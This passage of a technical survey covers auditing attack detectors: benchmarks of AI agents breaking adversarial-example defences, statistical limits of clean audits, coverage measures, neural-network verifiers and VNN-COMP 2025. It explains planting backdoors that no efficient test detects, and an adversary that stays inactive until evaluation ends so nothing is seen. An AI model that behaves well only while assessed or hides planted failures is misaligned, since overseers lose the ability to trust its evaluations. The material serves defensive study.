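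Results improved in the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. This version added a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, and an ensemble of several agents.

| Agent | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March version) | 54% | 21% |
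| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble | 87% | 37% |

Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap between the two columns to the state of research code, where the few lines that matter may lie among a thousand that don't. But the two sets contain different defences, and some of the real ones may be sound. The real set includes the adversarial training that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, which recomputes its attacks throughout training. Nasr and colleagues describe this as the only type of adversarial training shown to give meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it trained on. Even a perfect attacker might therefore fail to break some of the real implementations, and nobody knows how many. The 63% that the ensemble did not break presumably include both sound defences and weak ones, and the scores do not show which are which.

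The first column poorly predicts the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the teaching versions but broke fewer than half as many of the real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than 3.5 Sonnet on the teaching versions but better on the real ones. Success on tidy exercises is thus weak evidence that an agent would find a flaw in a vendor's product. An auditor who plants weaknesses to check an agent needs to plant them in code as untidy as the code in real products.

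The benchmark may also overstate the agents' ability. Other researchers have published attacks on some of its defences, and a model may have seen those attacks in training. Carlini and colleagues did not consider this a major concern in March 2025, because even the best agent had a low success rate and giving the model the published attack did not significantly improve that rate. Both reasons depend on the models being weak. A later model may make better use of attacks in its training data, which could raise its benchmark score but would not help it against a new detector that nobody has attacked yet.

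Carlini and colleagues also caution that they may have chosen poor settings or simplified some of the designs while getting so many defences to run. If an agent breaks the benchmark's version of a defence, the original may still be sound. Production software could be easier or harder for agents to attack than research code, because it is usually better organised and documented but can run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

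No AutoAdvExBench results for models released in 2026 appear to be public. *Claudini* (2026), which ran agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models, still quotes the benchmark's figures from March 2025. The 37% therefore comes from agents of mid-2025, and current agents can probably do better.

### How reliable an agent's report is

*Claudini* reports that by 2026 agents had begun to devise attack algorithms that outperform more than thirty published ones, mostly by recombining them. An auditor also needs an agent to carry out every test in a plan, do the sums correctly and write up the results. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tests whether agents can do this when auditing models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care.

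Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions for four tests, with pseudocode but no working code. One test altered the inputs with FGSM and measured how much the predictions worsened. Another checked whether the model's outputs reveal which patients were in its training data. The other two measured how well its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes and how much an input must change before the prediction changes. The agent had to write the programs, combine the four results into a score out of 100 and submit a report. A report earned full marks if its total score was within 5 points of a reference result hidden from the agent and each of the four components was within 0.10 of its reference value.

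In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each earned full marks on all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, did so on 11 of 18. Its failures included sessions that ended before it had written the report, an empty file and an arithmetic error in combining the four results. Unlike a missing report, a wrong total in a complete one could easily go unnoticed. The 54 runs cost about $47 in total.

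These results show how faithfully an agent carries out a given plan, not whether the plan would find a weakness. Sonnet 4.6's totals were identical across repeated runs, but Eniolade attributes this to the model's tendency to choose the same random seed as the reference solution. The scoring system comes from an earlier preprint by Eniolade that has not yet had independent peer review.

One of the marks shows why the plan matters. Two of the models, both boosted decision trees hardened by training on FGSM alterations, received a perfect 1.0 for resisting altered inputs. For these models, the agent's instructions were to compute the alterations on a simpler substitute model. Eniolade acknowledges that the hardening may have worked, or that the substitute may never have produced a harmful change, leaving the alterations little more than noise. The evaluation cannot distinguish between these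 explanations. The test also used the same kind of attack as the hardening, and McFadden and colleagues found with Android malware that resistance to one attack can reveal little about resistance to another.

That mark makes up 35% of the total. The breast-cancer model scored 90.41 overall, above the 80 points required for a "production" verdict. If a better attack had lowered the mark from 1.0 to 0.70, the total would have been 79.91 and the verdict only "conditional". Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 both matched the reference on this model in every run, but an agent that follows instructions well will carry out a weak audit as reliably as a strong one.

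### When attackers have the same agents

*Claudini* argues that evaluating a defence should, at a minimum, include having agents develop new attacks against it, as an automated form of adaptive attack. There is a good case for this, because a capable agent can notice that a gradient is zero, average over a defence's randomness, or rewrite an objective that leaves out half the system. When such an agent fails to break a defence, fewer flaws in the attack could explain the failure than when a fixed attack fails. In March 2025, the AutoAdvExBench agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so an auditor could afford to run several different models, which Jain and colleagues' pooled results suggest is worthwhile.

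Attackers can use the same tools. *Claudini* released the attacks its agents discovered and the code for evaluating them, and both auditors and attackers can download these. Timing favours the attacker, because an audit uses the agents available when it is run, while an attacker can wait for better ones.

The AutoAdvExBench results suggest how quickly a clean result can go out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real implementations, and Opus 4, which Anthropic released less than a year later, broke 30%. At least 17% of the implementations must therefore have withstood the first model but not the second, which is about one in five of the 87% that had looked sound. Their code had not changed, so a proof about it would still have held.

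A vendor auditing its own detector has one advantage, because it can give an agent full access while an outside attacker may see only the detector's verdicts. The audit might therefore find attacks that a stronger agent could later carry out from outside. How long this advantage lasts depends on how fast agents improve and whether the detector's code or model leaks. *Claudini* does not settle whether vendors or attackers will gain more as both automate.

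## What can be inferred when no evasion is found

An audit that finds no evasion provides some evidence about the detector. If the auditor drew the test inputs at random, the number of clean tests gives an upper limit on how often the detector fails on inputs drawn the same way. Auditors can also measure how much of the detector's behaviour the tests exercised, or estimate how often further testing would reveal new behaviour. All of these figures depend on how the auditor chose the tests, and an attacker has no reason to choose inputs the same way.

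### The bound for zero failures

Suppose that an auditor draws test inputs independently from a fixed source of malicious inputs, and that the detector misses an unknown share $p$ of what the source produces. The detector flags any one input with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a completely clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

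$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for $n$ above 30. At $n = 30$ the rule gives 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

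After 3,000 tests with no evasion, the 95% upper confidence limit on the detector's miss rate is about 0.1%. If the detector missed one input in 1,000, an auditor would see no evasions in 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time. The limit does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before testing.

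A miss rate of 0.1% may sound low, but attackers can keep trying. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 further independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

To bring that chance below 1%, the auditor would need a limit of about one in 100,000, which takes roughly 300,000 clean tests.

The tests also have to be independent, and audits can easily overcount them. Suppose a search makes 500 queries on each of 300 malware samples and finds no evasion. Counting all 150,000 queries as tests would give a limit of 0.002%. But the search chose each query based on the previous ones, so there are at most 300 independent tests, one per sample, and the limit is about 1%. This limit applies to the share of samples from the same source on which the same search, with the same budget, would succeed. If the 300 samples are variants of only 20 malware families, and the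 search would succeed on either all or none of the variants in each family, the limit is closer to 14%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents and does not count correlated actions within one episode as extra trials.

The formula is misleading when applied to the red-teaming of the request-screening system described earlier. Dividing 3 by the 198,000 attempts gives a limit of one in 66,000. But people trying to break a system learn from their failures and build on their near misses, so their attempts are not independent draws from a fixed source.

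The bound also covers only the failures that the tests would have detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For example, an audit of a malware detector can miss an evasion if the auditor's sandbox wrongly flags a working altered program as broken. If the auditor's checks recognise only half of the real evasions, 3,000 tests that find no evasion support a bound of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

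### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

Even a perfectly run set of independent tests supports a claim only about future inputs from the same source as the test inputs. Assuming that future cases will come from the same source is often a reasonable approximation in surgery, where nobody selects patients to make the operation fail, but not when an attacker is selecting inputs to make a detector fail.

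Suppose Zaro's attacker can choose from about 4.4 trillion combinations of extreme feature values. An auditor tests 3,000 of them at random, and the detector flags them all. The auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the combinations evade the detector, but that could still be 4.4 billion combinations. The attacker needs only one, and can use a gradient-based search to look for it directly instead of sampling at random.

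The auditor's tests can still bound the attacker's success rate if the two choose inputs in sufficiently similar ways. If the attacker is never more than $k$ times as likely as the auditor to try any given input, its success rate per try is at most $k$ times the auditor's limit. With a limit of 0.1%, a factor of 1,000 raises the bound to 100%, which rules out nothing. An attacker who has found one evasion and keeps sending it will usually exceed that factor by a wide margin.

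### Measuring what the tests covered

Random tests seldom reach rare behaviour. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves on only one 32-bit value, which a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting. Software engineers therefore also measure *coverage*, the share of certain items, often lines of code in ordinary software, that the tests have exercised. An auditor of a learned detector can choose among several kinds of item to count.

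An auditor can measure coverage against a list of attack types. Full coverage then means that the auditor has tried every type on the list, but it doesn't rule out evasion by attacks that the auditor left out or did not know about. Singh notes that dividing a fixed number of tests among more categories weakens the claim about each. If an auditor divides 3,000 tests equally among ten attack types and finds no evasion, the upper limit on the evasion rate for each type is about 1%, compared with 0.1% for the undivided set. For all ten limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to rise to about 1.75%.

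Another option is to divide the input space into regions. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure called *input domain coverage*, which uses a neural network to reduce each input to a small set of underlying features and measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. The paper reports that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. But a detector can flag one input in a region and miss another close by, so a region may still contain evasions even if the tests in it found none.

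The measure that researchers have studied most looks inside the model. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which outputs a number. *Neuron coverage*, which Pei and colleagues introduced, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\, u \in N : \mathrm{out}(u, x) > \tau \ \text{for some } x \in T \,\}\right|}{|N|}.$$

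Neuron coverage is the fraction of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold, chosen by the tester, on at least one test input. The idea is that an idle neuron may hold a rule that no test has checked, just as an unexecuted line of code may hold a bug. Counting executed lines of code would not reveal this, because a neural network runs much the same code on every input. For most of the models that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input exercised 100% of the code but less than 10% of the neurons.

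The program DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate new neurons and make several similar models disagree. A person does not have to label every input, because when one malware detector flags a file and another does not, one of them must be wrong. The program found thousands of errors in 15 models, including detectors for Android and PDF malware. Its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs.

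### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

DeepXplore's success does not show that neuron coverage helps to find errors, because the program also searched directly for inputs on which networks disagree. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this direct search probably explains the success. Coverage measures of this kind divide a network's possible behaviour into many small cells. The paper's preliminary experiments found adversarial examples spread throughout those cells, so a test that finds no error in a cell is only weak evidence that the cell contains none.

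In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether test sets with higher neuron coverage expose more errors. They took two standard attacks, one of them PGD, and added a term to the objective that rewards activity spread over more neurons. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of test images for eight models. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the attack's success, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results.

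The eight models classified images or steered cars, so the result may not carry over exactly to malware detectors. Harel-Canada and colleagues also stress that they measured correlation, not causation. They don't call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal when generating tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier experiment consistent with that warning. When researchers retrained models on tests from a coverage-driven tool, the models' quality did not rise with coverage, and the tool was less effective than PGD.

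Researchers have since proposed more elaborate measures. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes some that count combinations of neurons, clusters of similar outputs from a layer, or paths through several layers. One of the best known is Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary, both individually and together, and has no threshold to choose.

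Kim and colleagues question whether NLC measures coverage at all, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set includes both original tests. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order reduced NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so an auditor cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues add that no coverage measure reliably tracks how many faults the tests find. A few well-chosen edge cases may expose many errors while covering very little.

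*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested old and new coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. Adding either adversarial examples or texts with random noise to a set of ordinary texts raised coverage on most measures, but the adversarial examples raised it by only 0.32% more than the noise did. A rise in coverage therefore showed that the tests included something new, but gave almost no indication of whether the new inputs exposed an error. Some measures had no room to rise; at the lowest threshold, for example, the ordinary texts had already activated every neuron in BERT.

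The measures were better at tracking how varied a set of tests was, and ranked three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations. Ren and colleagues took the expected order from Yuan and colleagues' experimental design, in which a set of real inputs counts as more varied than noisy copies of a few originals. Kim and colleagues dispute that assumption, because copies that look alike to a person may produce very different activity inside the model. Neither study justifies treating high neuron coverage as evidence that few evasions remain.

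### Estimating how much is left to discover

Counting failures has a similar problem to counting neurons. *CAFD* (2026), a study of fault detection in neural networks, points out that a test set can produce many failures and still reveal only a few underlying faults. An auditor may therefore want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new *kind* of failure.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method for this from ecology. Ecologists who survey a rainforest catch only some of its insect species, and they estimate how much they have missed from the species they have caught only once. Böhme treats each test as a captured insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ tests, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next test shows a new kind is

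$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose we remove one of the $n$ tests at random. Its kind will be missing from the remaining tests only if it was the only example, which has probability $f_1/n$. When $n$ is large, the next test has almost the same chance of being a new kind. If an auditor runs 10,000 tests and sees 12 kinds of failure exactly once, the estimated chance is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so the auditor should expect to run about 830 more tests before finding another new kind.

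Böhme applied the method to *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make other software crash. The fuzzing program tested a widely used library for reading image files. Each kind of behaviour combined the path an input took through the library's code with whether the library crashed. A first crash would count as a new kind, so the estimate also serves as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

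After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash and had reached 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of seven in a million that the next input would reach a new path. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and had reached only 95 paths exactly once, so the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million. The expected wait for a new path had grown from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

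A related formula, which also uses the number of kinds seen twice, estimates how many kinds exist in total. The figures at 12 hours imply about 6,370 paths. After a week, the estimate was 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% too high, but it correctly indicated that the fuzzer still had many paths to find.

Böhme presents these estimates as a reply to Hamlet and Taylor, who had argued that a clean fuzzing run, however long, supports no confidence that a program is free of vulnerabilities. The reply works for inputs the fuzzer can produce from its starting files and its list of changes, and Böhme says in a footnote that every statistical claim holds only for those inputs.

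Neural networks and decision trees have no obvious equivalent of a path through code, so an auditor applying the method to a detector has to decide what counts as a kind, and the decision affects the estimate. For example, merging the 12 kinds of failure seen once into three broader kinds with four examples each lowers the estimate from 0.12% to zero. *CAFD* groups failures by similarity and then checks by hand whether each group has a single root cause. The method also gives an estimate of zero when an audit counts only failures and finds none, and the 3/$n$ limit is then more informative.

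The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that each test comes from the same distribution, whereas most searches for evasions use earlier results to choose the next input. Böhme's fuzzer did this too, and the estimates were still fairly accurate. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research that found existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts this way.

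The 0.12% estimate applies only to the auditor's method of generating tests. It is the chance that the next test generated that way reveals a new kind of failure. Failures that the method almost never produces add almost nothing to the figure, and those that require a change missing from its catalogue add nothing. An attacker using another method may find them immediately. For example, McFadden and colleagues' hardened random forest resisted the attack it had been trained against but not another. Running the first attack for longer and counting its rare successes would not have predicted how well the second worked.

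### Failures that no efficient test can find

An auditor can reduce this problem by adding search methods, but some failures can stay hidden from all of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can sell a customer a classifier containing planted failures that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Like much of modern cryptography, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

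The most general version of the theorem applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The trainer can produce an altered copy of the classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the altered copy gives a different answer. Without the key, no efficient algorithm limited to submitting inputs and reading the answers can find an input on which the copy and the original disagree.

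Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for classifiers trained with *random Fourier features*, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen functions before fitting a simple model. No efficient algorithm can tell whether the trainer planted failures in such a classifier, even when given the training data and a full description of the classifier. The proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is computationally hard. They prove a similar result for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming that sparse principal component analysis is computationally hard.

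More computing power or a cleverer AI agent does not get around these theorems, because any search the agent could practically run counts as an efficient algorithm. The theorems also limit what can be proved. Suppose a training method reliably produced robust classifiers, and someone could plant undetectable failures in them. A sound verifier could never prove the altered classifiers robust, because they aren't. If an efficient verifier regularly proved the honest ones robust, anyone could use it to tell the two kinds apart, which would contradict the theorem. An efficient, sound verifier could therefore prove almost none of the honest classifiers robust. Goldwasser and colleagues call the existence of such planted failures a "significant roadblock" to certifying robustness.

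The result assumes a dishonest trainer, so it gives an organisation that trains its own detector, with its own data and random numbers, no reason to expect planted failures. An organisation that buys a detector has more reason to worry, although the strongest version covers only two fairly simple kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a countermeasure related to randomised smoothing, which adds noise to each input, but it works only if the defender knows roughly how large the planted changes can be.

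### An adversary who waits for the audit to end

Statistical limits can also fail even when the statistics are sound, because an adversary holds back until the assessment ends. Singh studies this for robots and AI agents, but the argument applies to any system that an evaluator tests for a while and then approves. The evaluator runs a series of trials and checks whether each one produces an unwanted event. A valid certificate rarely goes to a system whose event rate is too high throughout the assessment. After certification, the system runs without further inspection. The adversary still has access and can see that the evaluator has issued the certificate.

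The adversary's best-known option is to do nothing until then. The evaluator then sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so no test can detect the adversary, however sophisticated the test may be. Singh proves that, after certification, the expected number of extra unwanted events is at least

$$H\,(v - p)\,(1 - \gamma).$$

$H$ is the number of uninspected trials that the certificate permits. The event has probability $v$ when the adversary is active and $p$ when the system runs unattacked, with $v > p$. The last factor is $1-\gamma$ because the evaluator must certify an unattacked system with at least that probability. The adversary can therefore act in the uninspected trials with probability at least $1-\gamma$, and each of the $H$ trials then adds $v - p$ events on average.

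For a detector, the event could be a missed attack. Suppose that an operator measures the miss rate on live attacks during a trial period, and that attackers hold back a new technique until the operator approves the detector. If the detector misses 2% of ordinary attacks and 30% of those using the new technique, and the operator approves good detectors 95% of the time, then over the next 1,000 attacks it will miss at least

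$$1000 \times (0.30 - 0.02) \times 0.95 = 266$$

more than expected. The length of the trial period does not appear in the formula. A longer or stricter trial reduces the figure only if it also makes the operator less willing to approve good detectors.

The certificate remains valid because it describes the event rate during the assessment, which was low. It is a mistake to use it as a forecast while someone who can change the rate still has access.

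Making the assessment more precise can also require many more trials. Singh calculates how many it takes to distinguish an event rate of 45% from one of 46%, when the evaluator must certify a system at the lower rate at least 95% of the time and one at the higher rate no more than 0.625% of the time. The answer is about 22,942 on average, whereas Singh's own assessment had a budget of 40. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so excluding a rise of half a point would take about four times as many trials. Testing for a rate near zero takes far fewer, because a single failure is strong evidence. At a rate of 45%, failures are routine, and chance variation easily hides a difference of one point.

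The assumptions behind Singh's bound would change if inspection continued after approval or if there were limits on what an adversary could do. A proof about the detector would also avoid the problem, because it covers even the permitted versions of an attack that attackers are holding back.

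## How the robustness of an existing detector is proved

A verifier is a program that checks every permitted version of an input at once, including versions that no attacker has sent. It calculates limits on the detector's output and tightens them until they show whether any permitted version changes the detector's decision, or until time runs out. This works well on small neural networks, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of units in the network.

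### What a verifier needs

A verifier takes a trained network with all its weights, a permitted set of inputs, and a property that the output should have, and tries to determine whether the property holds for every input in the set. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, put such questions about malware classifiers to two verifiers. In one group of questions, the input is a malware file shown as a 64-by-64-pixel image. The permitted set lets each of the 4,096 pixels become lighter or darker by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range, and the property is that the classifier still labels the file correctly. Changing the file or the limit makes a new question, and the researchers prepared 1,200 questions about files described by numerical features and 375 about images.

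A verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and a "violated" result should come with a counterexample. The verifier works from the detector's weights, so a customer who can only submit files to the detector needs the vendor's help to obtain a proof.

### A detector small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a detector reads two features and computes the score

$$s(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

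The attacker can set each feature anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the detector flags any input that scores at least 0.8.

*Interval bounds* track the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take. Here $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1 and 3, and $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1. The first ReLU therefore outputs between 1 and 3, and the second between 0 and 1. The score is at least $1 - 1 = 0$, which is less than 0.8, so the answer is "unknown".

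No permitted input scores 0, because that would require both $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, which happens only when both features are 0.5, and $x_1 - x_2 = 1$, which happens only when $x_1$ is 1.5. Interval bounds are loose because they allow the two quantities to vary independently.

*Linear bounds* keep track of the features by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. The first ReLU changes nothing here, because its input is always positive. The input to the second, $z = x_1 - x_2$, runs from −1 to 1, and over that range $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$. Substituting the line for the ReLU gives

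$$s(x) \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x_1 + 3x_2 - 1}{2} \;\ge\; 0.5.$$

This is closer to the truth, but still below 0.8.

An *exact encoding* describes each ReLU without approximation, so that a general-purpose solver can find the true minimum. If a ReLU has input $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l\,(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

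Setting the binary variable $a$ to 1 forces $y = z$, and setting it to 0 forces $y = 0$. The solver has to account for both settings for every ReLU whose input can be positive or negative.

*Branch and bound* splits the question into cases and computes bounds for each. One split is enough here. If $x_1 \le x_2$, the second ReLU outputs 0, and the score is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 1. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU outputs $x_1 - x_2$, and the score is $2x_2$, which is also at least 1. The property therefore holds, and the minimum score is exactly 1. Splitting would not have been enough with interval bounds, which still give 0 in the second case.

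| Method | Sound | Complete | Lower limit on the score | Answer at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Yes | No | 0 | Unknown |
| Linear bounds | Yes | No | 0.5 | Unknown |
| Exact encoding | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks | 1 | Holds |
| Branch and bound with linear bounds | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks, if it can keep splitting | 1 | Holds |

More exact methods usually take longer, so they can prove less under a time limit. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 40 questions about ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Interval bounds took less than a tenth of a second per question but proved none of the properties. An exact method proved 17 and reached the 15-minute time limit on another 17. An approximate method, which preserves more of the relationships between quantities than intervals do, proved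 19 and averaged less than a second per question.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

A network with $k$ ReLUs that can each be on or off has up to $2^k$ cases, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 ReLUs. Branch and bound can usually discard most of them in large groups, but no known method always avoids exponential growth. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample within given linear limits is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network could therefore also be used to quickly solve many scheduling, routing and logic problems that have no known fast solution.

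Wurm shows where the difficulty comes from by turning a logic puzzle into a ReLU network. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and $m$ clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the network has one input per variable. When every input is 0 or 1, the network's output $M(x)$ is the number of clauses satisfied. Rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to the nearest of the two never lowers the output.

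Suppose that a detector's score is $m - M(x)$ and its threshold is 1. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the corresponding input scores 0 and evades the detector. If none does, every input scores at least 1 and is detected. Proving the detector robust therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

Many puzzles are nonetheless easy to solve. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven verifiers settled all 100 correctly, while three others settled 59, 44 and 18.

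Wurm's main addition is to classify the complexity of security questions beyond robustness. Checking that raising a feature never lowers the score, for any input, is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, as is checking ordinary robustness. Existing tools that check output ranges can do it. Detecting a backdoor trigger is harder, because the verifier must determine whether a single trigger works on every input. When the trigger comes from a fixed set of values, the problem is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. No procedure can reduce it to a manageable number of robustness questions unless that hierarchy collapses, which most theorists do not expect. A tool that is good at proving robustness may therefore not be suited to ruling out backdoors.

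### Why random sampling gets worse with more features

If the threshold in the two-feature example rises to 1.05, the property is false. The evasions form a thin strip along one edge of the square, covering about 2.5% of its area. The chance that 100 random samples all miss the strip is

$$(1 - 0.025)^{100} \approx 8\%.$$

A tester would probably find an evasion, but only because the detector has so few features. Suppose instead that a detector adds up 2,381 features with equal weight, and that the attacker can move each one up or down by at most $\epsilon$. Moving them all down lowers the score by $2381\,\epsilon$. If a tester changes each feature at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by only

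$$\epsilon\sqrt{2381/3} \approx 28\,\epsilon,$$

or about 1.2% of the maximum. If an evasion needs just a tenth of the maximum shift, each random sample has less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of finding it. A single gradient step finds it immediately, and interval bounds give the exact minimum, because each feature enters the sum only once.

SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report by researchers who contribute to the verifier NNV, describes the same gap in practice. The researchers still found adversarial inputs for networks whose probability of being locally robust was above 99.999%.

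### The 2025 verification competition

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025 and one withdrew. The main track had 2,699 questions in 16 benchmarks, about networks ranging from roughly 100 parameters to 68 million. As in 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organizers then rescaled the scores in each benchmark so that the best tool received 100. Teams could choose between cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits for the questions in each benchmark could total at most six hours.

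The penalty discourages guessing. If a tool's answer of "holds" has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $10p - 150(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 93.75%.

α,β-CROWN won, settling 2,575 questions, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It adjusts its bounding lines to make the limits as tight as possible, adds the conditions from each split, and processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it can also use an exact encoding. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported the team's fourth consecutive win the year before.

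Two of the 2025 benchmarks involve detectors or closely related models. MalBeWare contains malware classifiers with 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs. Kaulen and colleagues had no description of it from its developers, but the sizes match those of the image classifiers that Robinette and colleagues tested. For example, a network that connects 4,096 pixels directly to 25 malware families has 102,425 parameters. If MalBeWare uses those networks, each question is whether a sample keeps the same *family* label. This is stricter than requiring the sample to stay flagged, since a file that moves from one malware family to another is still recognised as malware.

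safeNLP, the text-screening benchmark described earlier, covers two tasks. One classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. Each has a single hidden layer of 128 units. The developers produced the rewordings by changing characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase whole sentences. They also trained both classifiers against PGD attacks inside the resulting boxes. Even so, 647 of the 1,080 properties turned out to be false, although many of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

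| Tool | MalBeWare: proofs / counterexamples (of 150) | safeNLP: "holds" / counterexamples (of 1,080) | Incorrect answers in the main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 131 / 19 | 433 / 647 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 127 / 19 | 425 / 645 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 121 / 18 | 331 / 647 | 2 |
| nnenum | 125 / 12 | 340 / 636 | 0 |
| CORA | 88 / 9 | 338 / 644 | 20 |
| NNV | 49 / 4 | 172 / 176 | 19 |
| SobolBox | Did not take part | 413 / 215 | 437 |

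The first two columns of results count only answers the organizers accepted as correct, and the last column includes counterexamples a tool claimed but did not supply. On MalBeWare, the best tool settled every question, while NNV settled about a third. An "unknown" from one verifier is therefore weak evidence that a detector's robustness cannot be proved.

### When a search stands in for a proof

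Verifiers often search for a counterexample first, because finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary. NNV tests a fixed number of sample inputs before it computes any bounds, and attempts a proof only if none of them is a counterexample. SobolBox, the sampling tool described earlier, never attempts a proof and can return "holds" after the search alone. Since it ran on the same problems as the verifiers, the competition directly tests whether a search can replace a proof.

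Kaulen and colleagues give two counts of SobolBox's incorrect answers, 55 and 437. For the lower count, the organizers accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no margin of error when they reran it. For the higher count, they allowed a margin of one millionth, because rounding differs between machines. The higher count is more credible because the exact rule led the organizers to accept contradictory answers. On safeNLP, which has only 1,080 questions, they accepted 795 "holds" answers from SobolBox and 647 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN, so they must have accepted opposite answers to at least 362 questions.

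With the margin, SobolBox gave 740 correct "holds" answers across the main track and at least 382 false ones. Another 55 incorrect answers may have been false "holds" or missing counterexamples. Between 34% and 37% of its "holds" answers were wrong, far above the 6.25% error rate beyond which guessing loses points on average.

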